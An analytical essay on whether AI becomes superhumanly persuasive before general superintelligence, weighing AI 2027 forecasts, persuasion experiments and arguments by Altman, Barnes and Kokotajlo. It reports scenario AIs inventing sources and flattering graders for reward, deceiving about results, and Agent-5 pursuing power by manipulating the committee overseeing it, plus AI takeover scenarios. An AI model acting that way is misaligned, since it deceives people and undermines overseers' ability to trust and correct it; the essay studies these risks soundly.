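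To turn jumps into years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that jumps of equal size multiply the total research done so far by the same factor. In their main example, it takes 10 years of research to build an AI as good as the median researcher and 5 more to build the superhuman AI researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The jump from there to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. The jump to ASI is 1.5 times as large again, so it multiplies the total by 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4, to about 114 years. ASI therefore takes about 80 more years of research than the superintelligent AI researcher.

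The forecast's median is 95 years, not 80, because it comes from a simulation that tries many values for each quantity. The simulation also produces the interval's enormous upper end. With 7.5 jumps, the top of the forecast's likely range, the example above would give almost 15,000 years. Less favourable guesses about the earlier steps push the figure higher, but the forecast says a million years is probably too high.

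AI help then shortens these years. The forecast gives the superintelligent AI researcher a progress multiplier of 250 and ASI one of 2,000. The 95 years of human research would take 4.6 months at a constant 250 and 17 days at a constant 2,000. The multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000 along the way, and if it rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, the 95 years take about 58 days. This matches the simulation's median of 0.16 years, although its 80% interval runs from under four days to more than a century.

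The median date for ASI is April 2028, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027. The story has ASI in December 2027, because Kokotajlo and Lifland went on adjusting the forecast after they had settled the story's dates. They consider those dates nearly as plausible as their medians. (Adding 58 days to the median date for the superintelligent AI researcher, November 2027, gives January 2028. April is later because each stage has a small chance of a very long delay, and the medians of such lopsided distributions don't simply add up.)

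AIs can therefore gain a skill decades of human research before ASI but only weeks before it on the calendar. Suppose AIs became superhuman persuaders halfway through the 95 years, when humans working alone would still have needed 47.5 years to reach ASI. With the multiplier rising as before, ASI would follow about 15 days later.

Skills that arrive early get a much longer head start because AI speeds up research less at that stage. Two years' worth of human research takes 16 months at OpenBrain's early 2026 multiplier of 1.5, but only three days at a multiplier of 250. In the story, a month separates Agent-5's office politics from ASI. With multipliers between 250 and 2,000, that month is equivalent to 21 to 167 years of human research, so the two abilities could be very far apart in difficulty even though they arrive only a month apart.

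All of this assumes that faster AI research speeds up AIs' progress in persuasion by the same amount. That might not hold if an AI has to practise on people, who won't reply any faster. A company could run millions of short conversations at once, so its AI could still learn quickly how to win over strangers, but a six-month lobbying campaign would still take six months. If institutional persuasion required that sort of experience, the need for it might delay ASI, since an AI without that skill wouldn't count as ASI.

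### How far other skills lag behind AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect other abilities to follow AI research with "varying levels of lag". They expect companies to automate AI research early because the companies have a strong incentive and easy access to the data, and because the work relies on cognitive skills. They expect the lag to be short because much of what makes an AI extremely good at research should carry over to other fields, especially if its training covers general skills.

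They estimate the lag as the half jump mentioned above. In the main example, half a jump straight after the superintelligent AI researcher would take about 17 years of human research, or 25 days at a multiplier of 250. *AI 2027* makes a similar assumption about Agent-5, which has had no explicit training outside AI research but can quickly teach itself to surpass top experts in other fields if given the chance.

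The forecast's section on ASI doesn't mention persuasion or any other social skill. Its estimate of half a jump is a single guess for every skill outside AI research, and it has to be long enough for the slowest one because ASI requires all of them. A skill of average difficulty would arrive sooner. The forecast doesn't indicate whether persuasion is average, slow or well ahead of AI research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are wary of predicting which skills will prove difficult. They think there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher. One of their reasons is Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy can be hard for machines, and the reverse. Coding and research judgement are skills that the same people use in the same job. If it is that uncertain whether research judgement will lag behind coding, we should be even less sure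 where persuasion falls.

Other skills might not lag behind AI research. The forecast discusses an argument by Erdil and Barnett, of the research group Epoch, that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AIs may take it over only after most other work. If so, superhuman persuasion could easily come before the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research takes broad abilities but still expect companies to automate it early, noting that coding has been one of the jobs most susceptible to automation so far. But the automation of coding is only weak evidence about whether persuasion is harder or easier than the rest of AI research.

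### From "every" task to "virtually all"

ASI implies superhuman persuasion only if "every cognitive task" is taken literally, and *AI 2027* doesn't apply that phrase strictly. It dates ASI to December 2027, but a footnote to its account of mid-2028 mentions a short period in which some humans are still better than Agent-5 at some niche skills. Agent-5 has read every book on every subject but has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions. If any of those niche skills is a cognitive task, Agent-5 didn't fully meet the definition in December 2027.

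Persuasion as a whole is too broad to be a niche skill, and Agent-5 is already superhuman at corporate politics by that point in the story. Still, some specialised kinds of persuasion could be among the exceptions. An experienced hostage negotiator, for instance, may know things she has never written down.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later dropped the word "every". Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025 to replace its earlier forecasts, has five milestones, and the last two cover only "virtually all" cognitive tasks.

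| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | What this implies about persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Nothing |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research, with judgement about experiments equal to the best human researcher's | Nothing |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Surpass the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | Nothing |
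| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Probably matches the best persuaders |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Surpass the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Probably far surpasses the best persuaders |

The coding and research milestones are now easier to reach because they no longer require 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed. For the two general milestones, the AI Futures Project defines "virtually all" with a test. TED-AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. ASI must be able to do the same at a level far above the best humans.

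Persuasion could in principle belong to the other 5%. This seems unlikely for everyday persuasion, because people who sell, recruit or raise money by phone and email work in many different jobs, and an AI that couldn't persuade anyone would fail at a lot of them. The definition is more likely to leave out persuasion in institutional politics. Lobbyists and politicians do much of their persuading in person, and jobs that people can't do remotely don't count towards the 95%. An AI could therefore qualify as ASI under the new definition and still be less persuasive than a good lobbyist in Washington.

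TED-AI is a useful addition because it marks the level of the best humans, which is where superhuman persuasion begins. The original list went straight from milestones in AI research to an AI far above everyone at everything. If persuasion is a fairly typical skill, AIs should become superhuman at it around the time of TED-AI or a little earlier. The model's date for TED-AI isn't independent evidence about persuasion, though, because the AI Futures Project calculates its general milestones from the AI's research ability, using a conversion it describes as very rough.

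The new model also changes what "twice the gap" means. The AI Futures Project imagines drawing unlimited numbers of people from the relevant population to find how rare someone as good as the AI would be, then converts that rarity into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the best persuader were four standard deviations above the median (about one person in 30,000), ASI would have to be twelve above (roughly one in 10³³).

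Because this method only ranks persuaders, it gives the same answer whether one measures them by shares, odds or some other score. But it can't remove a real ceiling on persuasion. If one person in a million already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, an AI could at best tie with her.

ASI could also arrive much longer after superhuman persuasion than in the original forecast, because the new model predicts slower progress. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project put the chance of getting from the automated coder to ASI within a year at 26%, and within three years at 43%. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% after considering factors that the model leaves out. Kokotajlo still expected basically the same sequence of events as in the story, perhaps taking a year or two longer. Even if the order stays the same, slower progress could extend persuasion's lead from weeks to years.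 At a constant multiplier of 25, the 47.5 years of research that took 15 days in the earlier example would take almost two years.

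## Whether persuasive skill is a by-product or a trained skill

When an AI becomes a superhuman persuader depends partly on how it acquires the skill. If persuasive skill is a by-product of general capability or of training for other tasks, it should arrive as those advance. If it takes deliberate training, its arrival depends on when somebody decides to do that training, which could be long before the first superhuman coder.

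In *AI 2027*, persuasive skill is a by-product. Neither the story nor the appendices on training, alignment and superpersuasion describe OpenBrain training an AI to persuade people. The closest case is when the public version of Safer-4 gets a secret instruction to improve public sentiment around AI. That version is already superhuman, so the instruction only gives it a purpose for a skill it already has.

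### How the Agents learn to persuade

Agent-5 has no explicit training outside AI research, so it has to teach itself persuasion from what *AI 2027* calls "easily available materials". These might include books on negotiation, politicians' memoirs and decades of published experiments on what changes people's minds.

Agent-5 can learn persuasive technique from books, but not what a particular executive fears. It has access to OpenBrain's Slack messages and emails, which would show this, as well as who defers to whom and which arguments have worked before. If this data accounts for much of its skill at corporate politics, Agent-5 should be most persuasive inside OpenBrain. It has no comparable archive for Congress or the cabinet, at least until December 2027, when senior officials begin talking to it for hours a day.

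Long before Agent-5, OpenBrain's training also rewards AIs for looking good. People or other AIs grade a model's work, and training strengthens whatever earned a high grade. Graders can't always tell good work from work that only seems good, so the model learns to make its work look good as well as to do good work. In one example from *AI 2027*, models learned to cite sources because human raters preferred claims that had them, and they invent a source when no real one exists. By late 2025, Agent-1 may have a "drive" towards self-presentation, a tendency to frame its results in the best possible light. In March 2027, OpenBrain gives Agent-3 research challenges with the rule "The more impressive it is, the higher your score."

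An appendix to *AI 2027* suggests how training could give Agent-3 a habit of flattery. While learning to carry out long tasks, Agent-3 finds that impressing and flattering people helps with almost any goal. At first it flatters them in order to be a more helpful assistant. Reasoning this through each time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes that step, and Agent-3 ends up flattering people as an end in itself. The appendix presents this as a very uncertain guess about AI psychology.

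Convincing a grader is a narrow form of persuasion. The grader wants the work to be good, has limited time to check it and may know less about the subject than the AI does. The Oversight Committee is in much the same position when it judges Agent-5 in November 2027, so years of impressing graders would be useful practice for persuading it, but much worse practice for winning over a hostile voter. AIs also do more of the grading as the scenario goes on. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 evaluate Agent-4, which learns exactly how to look good to Agent-3, and some of those tricks may not work on people.

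Flattery therefore doesn't quite fit the by-product category, because the grades reward it even though OpenBrain doesn't intend to teach it and tries to train it away. The rest of Agent-5's political skill fits well, since nothing in OpenBrain's training rewards lobbying a senator or managing a committee.

### Is persuasion more like hacking or research taste?

By-products of the same training can emerge at very different times, and some related skills emerge only with extra training. In *AI 2027*, hacking is a clear example of the first and research taste of the second.

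In AI 2027, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a by-product of the exercises that teach it to write code and browse the web. In early 2026, it matches a top professional team at hacking tasks that take the team four hours. Hacking is close to the skills OpenBrain is already training, and coding is easy to give automatic feedback on because a computer can run a program and check whether it works.

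Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what to learn from them. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. *AI 2027* attributes this gap to slow feedback and scarce data, since it may take months to find out whether a research idea works, and there are far fewer research projects to learn from than programs. To train taste, OpenBrain has to build special environments in which a thousand copies of Agent-3 work together on research challenges. The best human researchers still contribute useful judgement in June.

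Persuading a stranger in a short conversation looks more like hacking. A researcher can ask someone's opinion, let an AI talk to them for ten minutes and ask again. Companies also have enormous numbers of conversations to learn from, and explaining things clearly is already a large part of a chatbot's job. The main difference from hacking is that a computer can't check the result by itself. Checking requires a person whose mind might change, or a reliable prediction of how that person would react.

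Institutional politics looks more like research taste, and in some ways it is harder to learn. A lobbyist may spend a year on one vote and never find out whether her work made a difference. The records are mostly private, and nobody can rerun the vote with a different argument.

An AI company could try to avoid the slow feedback by training in simulation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a simulator in which one language model tries to persuade another over several turns. The training method estimates the listener's beliefs during the conversation and rewards the persuader for progress, so the persuader gets feedback before the final outcome. Models trained this way outperformed models that were only prompted or were rewarded only at the end. They also did well against listener models that were new to them. But every listener was an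 AI, so the result doesn't establish that the skill would work on people, let alone on a committee over several months.

OpenBrain also trains Agent-4 in a kind of simulator, a set of giant virtual corporations made up of its own copies. *AI 2027* describes these copies as far more alike than the members of a human organisation, with much less division into factions, so Agent-4 would learn to coordinate but would rarely have to win over a rival.

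In the story, research taste needs special training because its feedback is slow and its data scarce. Corporate politics has the same problems, yet Agent-5 masters it without special training. The best explanation is that Agent-5 learns far more from each example than Agent-3 did. *AI 2027* says that the gap between human and AI learning efficiency is closing rapidly by September 2027, although Agent-4 still needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn a skill. On this account, political skill comes late because it requires an AI that can learn from a few cases.

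### Alexander's case for learnable charisma

Alexander's argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* also depends on efficient learning. He calls charisma "a normal, non-magical human skill" and suggests that charismatic people probably learn social skills from fewer interactions than others need. A superintelligent AI would learn exceptionally fast, so it could become charismatic in the same way. He attributes the expectation that an AI could invent starships but remain socially clumsy to the influence of 1960s science fiction.

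Alexander adds that an AI would be formidable even if it could never surpass the best humans. It could combine talents usually found in different people, such as the charm of Bill Clinton and the strategic skill of Dominic Cummings, the British political adviser. It could also choose its appearance. He asks readers to imagine a video call with the most attractive person they have ever seen instead of a clumsy robot.

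The argument makes it plausible that an AI could learn charisma, but not that it would do so as a by-product of other training rather than through deliberate training. Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander calls persuasion and politics "trainable skills", which is compatible with either route. If the key is learning a lot from a few interactions, mainly very advanced AIs could gain charisma as a by-product. A less efficient learner could still acquire it from millions of conversations, but a company would have to collect them and train the AI on them.

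Alexander's other argument, that people would cluster just below any natural limit on charisma, doesn't rule out a limit set by the listener. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) notes that some influential theories of communication propose hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded.

Experiments with AI allow a rough version of Alexander's clustering test. In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues (*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, 2024). They showed the messages to some of their 25,982 American participants and asked all of them how much they agreed with a policy. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points compared with no message.

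Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain from each added parameter shrank quickly. Each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, so the same improvement took billions more parameters for a small model and hundreds of billions more for a large one. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Alexander would expect this sort of clustering near a limit.

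The researchers found a mundane explanation for it. They scored each model on whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they allowed for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they had nothing left to gain from writing more coherently. (The team hadn't planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.)

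In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The format shouldn't have mattered much if the 2024 results had clustered because listeners couldn't be persuaded further, so the clustering probably reflected what a short message can do.

Listeners may still limit persuasion at higher levels of skill. In the 2025 study, participants kept only 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion a month after talking to GPT-4o. The researchers also doubt that many people would choose to have a long, demanding political discussion with a chatbot outside a paid survey. Neither problem would hold Agent-5 back much in December 2027, when officials rely on it for their daily work and it can repeat its advice as often as needed.

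The experiments therefore give no reason to go beyond the team's weak prediction that extreme persuasive ability is possible.

### General capability against targeted training

If persuasion were purely a by-product of general capability, more capable models should persuade better without being trained for it. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the largest test of this idea. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

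The study varied the size of the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about the listener.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | +0.63 |
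| Training on examples of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Information about the listener | +0.43 |

Computing power had a steady but modest effect on persuasion, estimated at 1.59 points per tenfold increase across all the models and 1.83 among open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training. The researchers found no reliable effect among commercial models, which differ in many other ways. GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinion by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), although both were probably much larger models.

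The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most revealing. They were probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from 100 times as much computing power. The difference must come from post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, and the study gives no sign that the company was aiming for persuasion. If OpenAI was only trying to make GPT-4o more helpful or more pleasant to talk to, the extra persuasiveness was a by-product of that training.

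The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade, which is better evidence about deliberate training. They first trained open models to imitate more than 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this had no significant effect. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the predictor chose one. This raised the persuasiveness of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

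The same method added only 0.63 points for commercial models. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the predictor less to choose from. The method did not change the persuading model, so a more capable AI might do the same unaided by considering several replies and predicting how the listener would react. The researchers regard their result as a lower bound, since the predictor could only choose among replies that followed the same strategy.

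The model's instructions affected its persuasiveness more than information about the listener did. Of the eight strategies the study tested, the best was to provide facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from political psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Using the listener's views, and in some cases their age and politics, never helped by more than a point with any method.

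The weak effect of personal information seems to conflict with the story's emphasis on Slack and email, but the two situations are very different. A survey participant's age and party reveal much less than years of a colleague's messages do. In a nine-minute conversation about taxes, an AI also has no chance to use the fact that one executive always defers to another.

The more persuasive conversations contained more information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between the conditions the researchers tested. They concluded that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this prediction against champion debaters.

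### The cost in accuracy

The more persuasive models also made more false claims. Across all conversations, the researchers rated 81% of claims as accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly. Selecting the most persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.22 percentage points. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 points less accurate.

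False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model to invent information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracies is that models make more mistakes when they try to produce many facts quickly.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal information. The estimated shift was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.5 points. Almost 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

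This pattern resembles Agent-3's dishonesty about its results in April 2027, though the cause may be different. Agent-3 deceives people because its training rewarded impressive results, whereas the models in the experiment may simply make more errors when they say more.

### Evidence from 2026

No one seems to have replicated the whole 2025 study yet. The closest study is a smaller experiment by Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, which tested several stages of training. They started with an open model of 8 billion parameters and trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed more minds than the other. The 835 American participants read a text about each of ten divisive issues.

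The results are almost the reverse of those from 2025, when imitating good examples failed and choosing between better and worse replies worked. Training on persuasive arguments made the model more persuasive than the conspiracy training had, by a fairly small 0.30 standard deviations. Training on better and worse arguments added nothing.

The conflict may be less serious than it looks. A model just trained on conspiracy websites has more to learn from good arguments than an ordinary chatbot does. The experiment also used learning from pairs instead of the 2025 method of picking the best of 12 replies, and its participants read texts instead of having conversations. Its results also call for caution because GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 study, where GPT-4 Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive. The experiment may have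 been too small, or its texts too weak, to show effects that a larger study would find.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that persuasiveness depends heavily on the circumstances. Differences in the model, the form of the conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of the variation between studies. But the analysis included only 12 results, so a good fit is not very surprising.

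Together, the experiments show that training can make a model more persuasive, but not which kind of training works best. The 2025 study deserves the most weight because it was far larger and used real conversations.

### What research training would leave out

Agent-5 specialises in research, but the Agents also get general training, first on roughly an internet's worth of text and then as helpful chatbots. Modest persuasive skill is clearly a by-product of such training. In a 2024 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained none of their models to persuade, yet some with 7 to 13 billion parameters wrote messages about as persuasive as those of human researchers. One small model, trained on just 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, was about as persuasive as a version that Meta had trained much more extensively.

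More computing power in training would also make models slightly more persuasive. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds datacentres that can put 10²⁸ calculations into training a model, about 22 times the estimate for Grok-3. On the trend from the 2025 study, this would make a conversation about two points more persuasive. This is a long extrapolation, and the trend may not hold for commercial models, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in persuasive skill from computing power alone.

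Research training should help more directly, because it teaches an AI to find relevant evidence and present it quickly, the abilities that seem to matter most in short political conversations. An AI trained to check its facts might avoid the usual loss of accuracy, though the experiments didn't test one. It could also read the research on persuasion and choose the best strategy itself, a choice that added more than two points in the 2025 study.

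On this evidence, a research AI without persuasion training would be only slightly less persuasive in short conversations. The best training method in the 2025 study made commercial models less than one point more persuasive. But a company that made a serious effort might do much better, since the study's estimate for the best combination of methods was 69% above the average.

Research training might not give an AI any inclination to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that training models on persuasive texts about harmless topics made them more likely to argue unprompted for positions on controversial and harmful ones. Adjusting a model's internal activity to bring out particular personality traits did not reliably have this effect. Agent-5 doesn't need such training, because Agent-4 has given it the goal of gaining power and persuasion helps it do that. A research AI without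 that goal might be just as capable of persuading people but rarely try.

There is much less evidence about institutional politics. No experiment here lasted longer than a short conversation or let the AI build trust by being useful. Skill at organizing evidence would probably help in front of a committee, especially one that has to judge technical questions. Knowing when to stay silent, whom to approach first or which official might expose a threat takes a different kind of judgement, and nobody has shown that research training produces it.

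The two routes also lead to different dates. *AI 2027* expects superhuman political skill to appear in November 2027 if nobody trains for it, so that date depends on how quickly OpenBrain's research AIs improve. Superhuman persuasion in short conversations could arrive sooner, because it needn't depend on OpenBrain's progress. Researchers have already used methods that target persuasion to make a model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, and a company or political campaign could use the same methods on a much stronger model.

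## The case that superhuman persuasion arrives before general superintelligence

The best-known prediction that superhuman persuasion will come early is Sam Altman's. In a one-sentence social media post on 25 October 2023, he predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and added that the results could be very strange. The University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, showing 3.7 million views.

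Altman gave no reasons and did not define his key terms. Persuasion could mean winning a conversation, outmanoeuvring a board or convincing anyone of anything. General intelligence could mean artificial superintelligence (ASI) or something less, such as beating the best humans at most tasks. "Well before" could mean months or decades.

A week after the post, Lee (2023) asked several commentators about it in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Phil Siegel, who founded a centre for disaster preparedness, thought some AI was "already at that point", since a system built to draw false conclusions could persuade people that those conclusions were correct. Aiden Buzzetti, the president of a political group called the Bull Moose Project, saw no substance to the idea yet and thought a persuasive AI would be no different from a rhetorically gifted human. They were looking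 at the same chatbots and seem to have disagreed mainly about what would count as superhuman persuasion.

Altman returned to the subject in October 2025, in an on-stage interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He said that most people who think about AI safety worry about bad people using AI or about AI deliberately taking over, but that he found a third possibility scarier, that AI models "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to the same model, and it keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

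Altman's claim about accidental influence differs from his 2023 claim because accidental influence depends more on reach than on skill. He said in the same interview that 10% of the world, about 800 million people, would use ChatGPT that week. A model could change each user's views less than a mediocre canvasser would and still shift public opinion more than any campaign. That could happen without superhuman persuasion and before any of the milestones in *AI 2027*.

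Altman was more cautious about persuasion inside institutions. He thought an AI could learn the public side of a chief executive's job, but he expected people to keep trusting other humans far more than AIs, even irrationally. An AI might therefore make good decisions for a company long before its staff and the public were comfortable with it in charge. He also doubted that GPT-6 would have the intangible knowledge that OpenAI gets from human experts when dealing with foreign governments. These remarks are more consistent with superhuman persuasion arriving early in conversation than in institutional politics.

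### How OpenAI classified persuasion

In December 2023, two months after Altman's post, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Persuasion was one of four capabilities it tracked, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each was rated separately, from low to critical. A model would be rated critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

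OpenAI treated persuasion as a separate capability that could become dangerous while the others remained harmless. When it assessed GPT-4o in 2024, it rated persuasion as borderline medium and the other three capabilities as low. These ratings are weak evidence for Altman's order, because a medium rating only meant that the model was about as persuasive as ordinary human writing. The scales also had no common unit, so a higher rating for persuasion didn't show that the model was closer to superhuman at persuasion than at the other capabilities.

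OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities in April 2025, though it continued to track AI's ability to improve itself. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The revised framework reserved tracking for risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly if it works by slowly changing many people's opinions.

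The revision tells us how OpenAI wanted to manage persuasion, but not when it expected the skill to become superhuman.

### Why persuasion might not have to wait

The arguments that Altman omitted appear in older writing. Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, wrote *Persuasion Tools* for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, when he expected AI to shift the balance between persuaders and their targets before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) developed the case in more detail, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman.

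Kokotajlo argued that persuasion is not "AGI-complete", meaning that an AI can become good at it without matching humans' general ability. Some of the tools he described don't need to hold a conversation. An analyser tests which messages work on which audiences, and a coach reads everything available about a person and tells a human what to say to that person next. A chatbot that isn't capable enough to be a good companion might still make a good coach, because predicting someone's reaction can be easier than talking to them.

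Barnes also argued that persuasion requires less long-term planning. A conversation lasts minutes or hours. Even if training rewards an AI for what the listener believes several days later, this is much easier to learn than acting in the world for months or years. The AI can begin by imitating skilled human persuaders, and the listener's tone gives it an early sign of whether it is succeeding. Persuading someone in conversation doesn't require designing experiments or writing code, so an AI could become superhuman at it before there is a superhuman coder.

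Barnes also guessed that persuasion depends mostly on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and seeming to belong to the listener's group, and less on careful argument. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, facts and evidence worked better than the psychological techniques tested. But language models are good at producing facts quickly, so Barnes may have been right about the timing for the wrong reason.

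Barnes imagined spending $100 million to collect feedback from people paid $20 an hour to talk to an AI and then report their opinions. That would buy 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations, about 530 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train a model to pick persuasive replies. Their model did little to make commercial chatbots more persuasive, so feedback may not help much. Still, tens of millions of conversations might reveal strategies that can't be detected in tens of thousands.

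*Persuasion Tools* describes a strategy an AI might use, in which it challenges a listener with a puzzling argument, sympathises with their confusion, changes the subject, and makes its real case a week later. Most versions of this plan would fail. A human propagandist never has enough attempts to find the version that works on a particular kind of person, but an AI with records of millions of similar conversations might find it.

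Kokotajlo has since become more aware of the difficulty. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a company trying to influence its users would have to measure whether it was succeeding and train on the result, which he called "a substantial technical problem". Barnes had anticipated part of this, noting that people's answers just after a conversation are easy to collect but may not last, affect behaviour or even be sincere.

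She suggested a way around the first of these problems. An AI can persuade someone to trust it more than other sources, and it doesn't need to change their mind permanently in one conversation as long as they come back before the effect wears off. This would help with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, though only among people who want to come back.

Commercial and political demand is the weakest of the arguments about timing, because it makes it likely that someone will work on persuasion but not that persuasion will come first. Barnes put spending on digital advertising at roughly $400 billion in 2020 and guessed that governments spend tens of billions a year on propaganda. Makers of games and companion apps also want charming characters. But she noted that a rich industry doesn't always produce the research it would profit from. DeepMind, not a drug company, built AlphaFold,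 the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenBrain has a stronger reason to automate AI research than to work on persuasion, since automating research speeds up everything else it does.

The low cost of running many copies of an AI matters more, but mainly for how much influence AI has. A friend or spouse probably changes someone's views more than any advertisement does, but a campaign can't provide every voter with someone that close. AI removes that limit, so Barnes concluded that it could have a very large effect on opinion without being superhuman at persuasion. Kokotajlo thought that even an analyser that helped a group's ideas spread 10% more would be a big deal. A million average persuaders could swing an election even if each were less persuasive than a professional, so an early rise in AI influence wouldn't prove Altman right.

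### The odds Barnes gave

Barnes did not think early arrival was likely. She estimated the chance that $100 million of effort, on top of ordinary progress in AI, could produce a persuasive system at least a year before AI was capable of long-term strategic planning.

| Type of persuasion | What the AI achieves with about half of people | Chance of a lead of a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | They trust it above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
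| Companion | They bond with it over some months, and it influences their opinions as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They turn to it for advice they can't check and let it filter their news | 30% |

She called these numbers "very made-up" and expected them to change a lot with more thought. They are for a harder question than Altman's, so they conflict with his confidence less than they seem to. The first type of persuasion requires more than beating the best human, who might also fail to win over half of a forewarned audience. Long-term planning could also arrive well before ASI, which leaves less time for persuasion to arrive first. Someone could accept the 15% and still think that AI will probably out-argue professional campaigners a year or more before it is superhuman at everything.

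Barnes thought persuasion's lead over general superintelligence would matter only if AI progress was fairly slow, because people take years to adopt companions and assistants. *AI 2027* puts nine months between the superhuman coder and ASI. At that pace, an AI could become superhuman in conversation first, but society would have little time to feel the effects.

### Kokotajlo's earlier order

Kokotajlo put persuasion much earlier in his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, than he did in AI 2027. In the earlier scenario, companies and governments are already training large models for propaganda in 2024, two years before AI assistants work well. By 2026, the most advanced propaganda systems use audience reactions as a training signal. The internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own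 censorship and propaganda.

The published story stops there, but Kokotajlo later wrote that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over that year. That puts AIs trained to persuade about three years before the takeover. In *AI 2027*, superhuman persuasion first appears one month before ASI.

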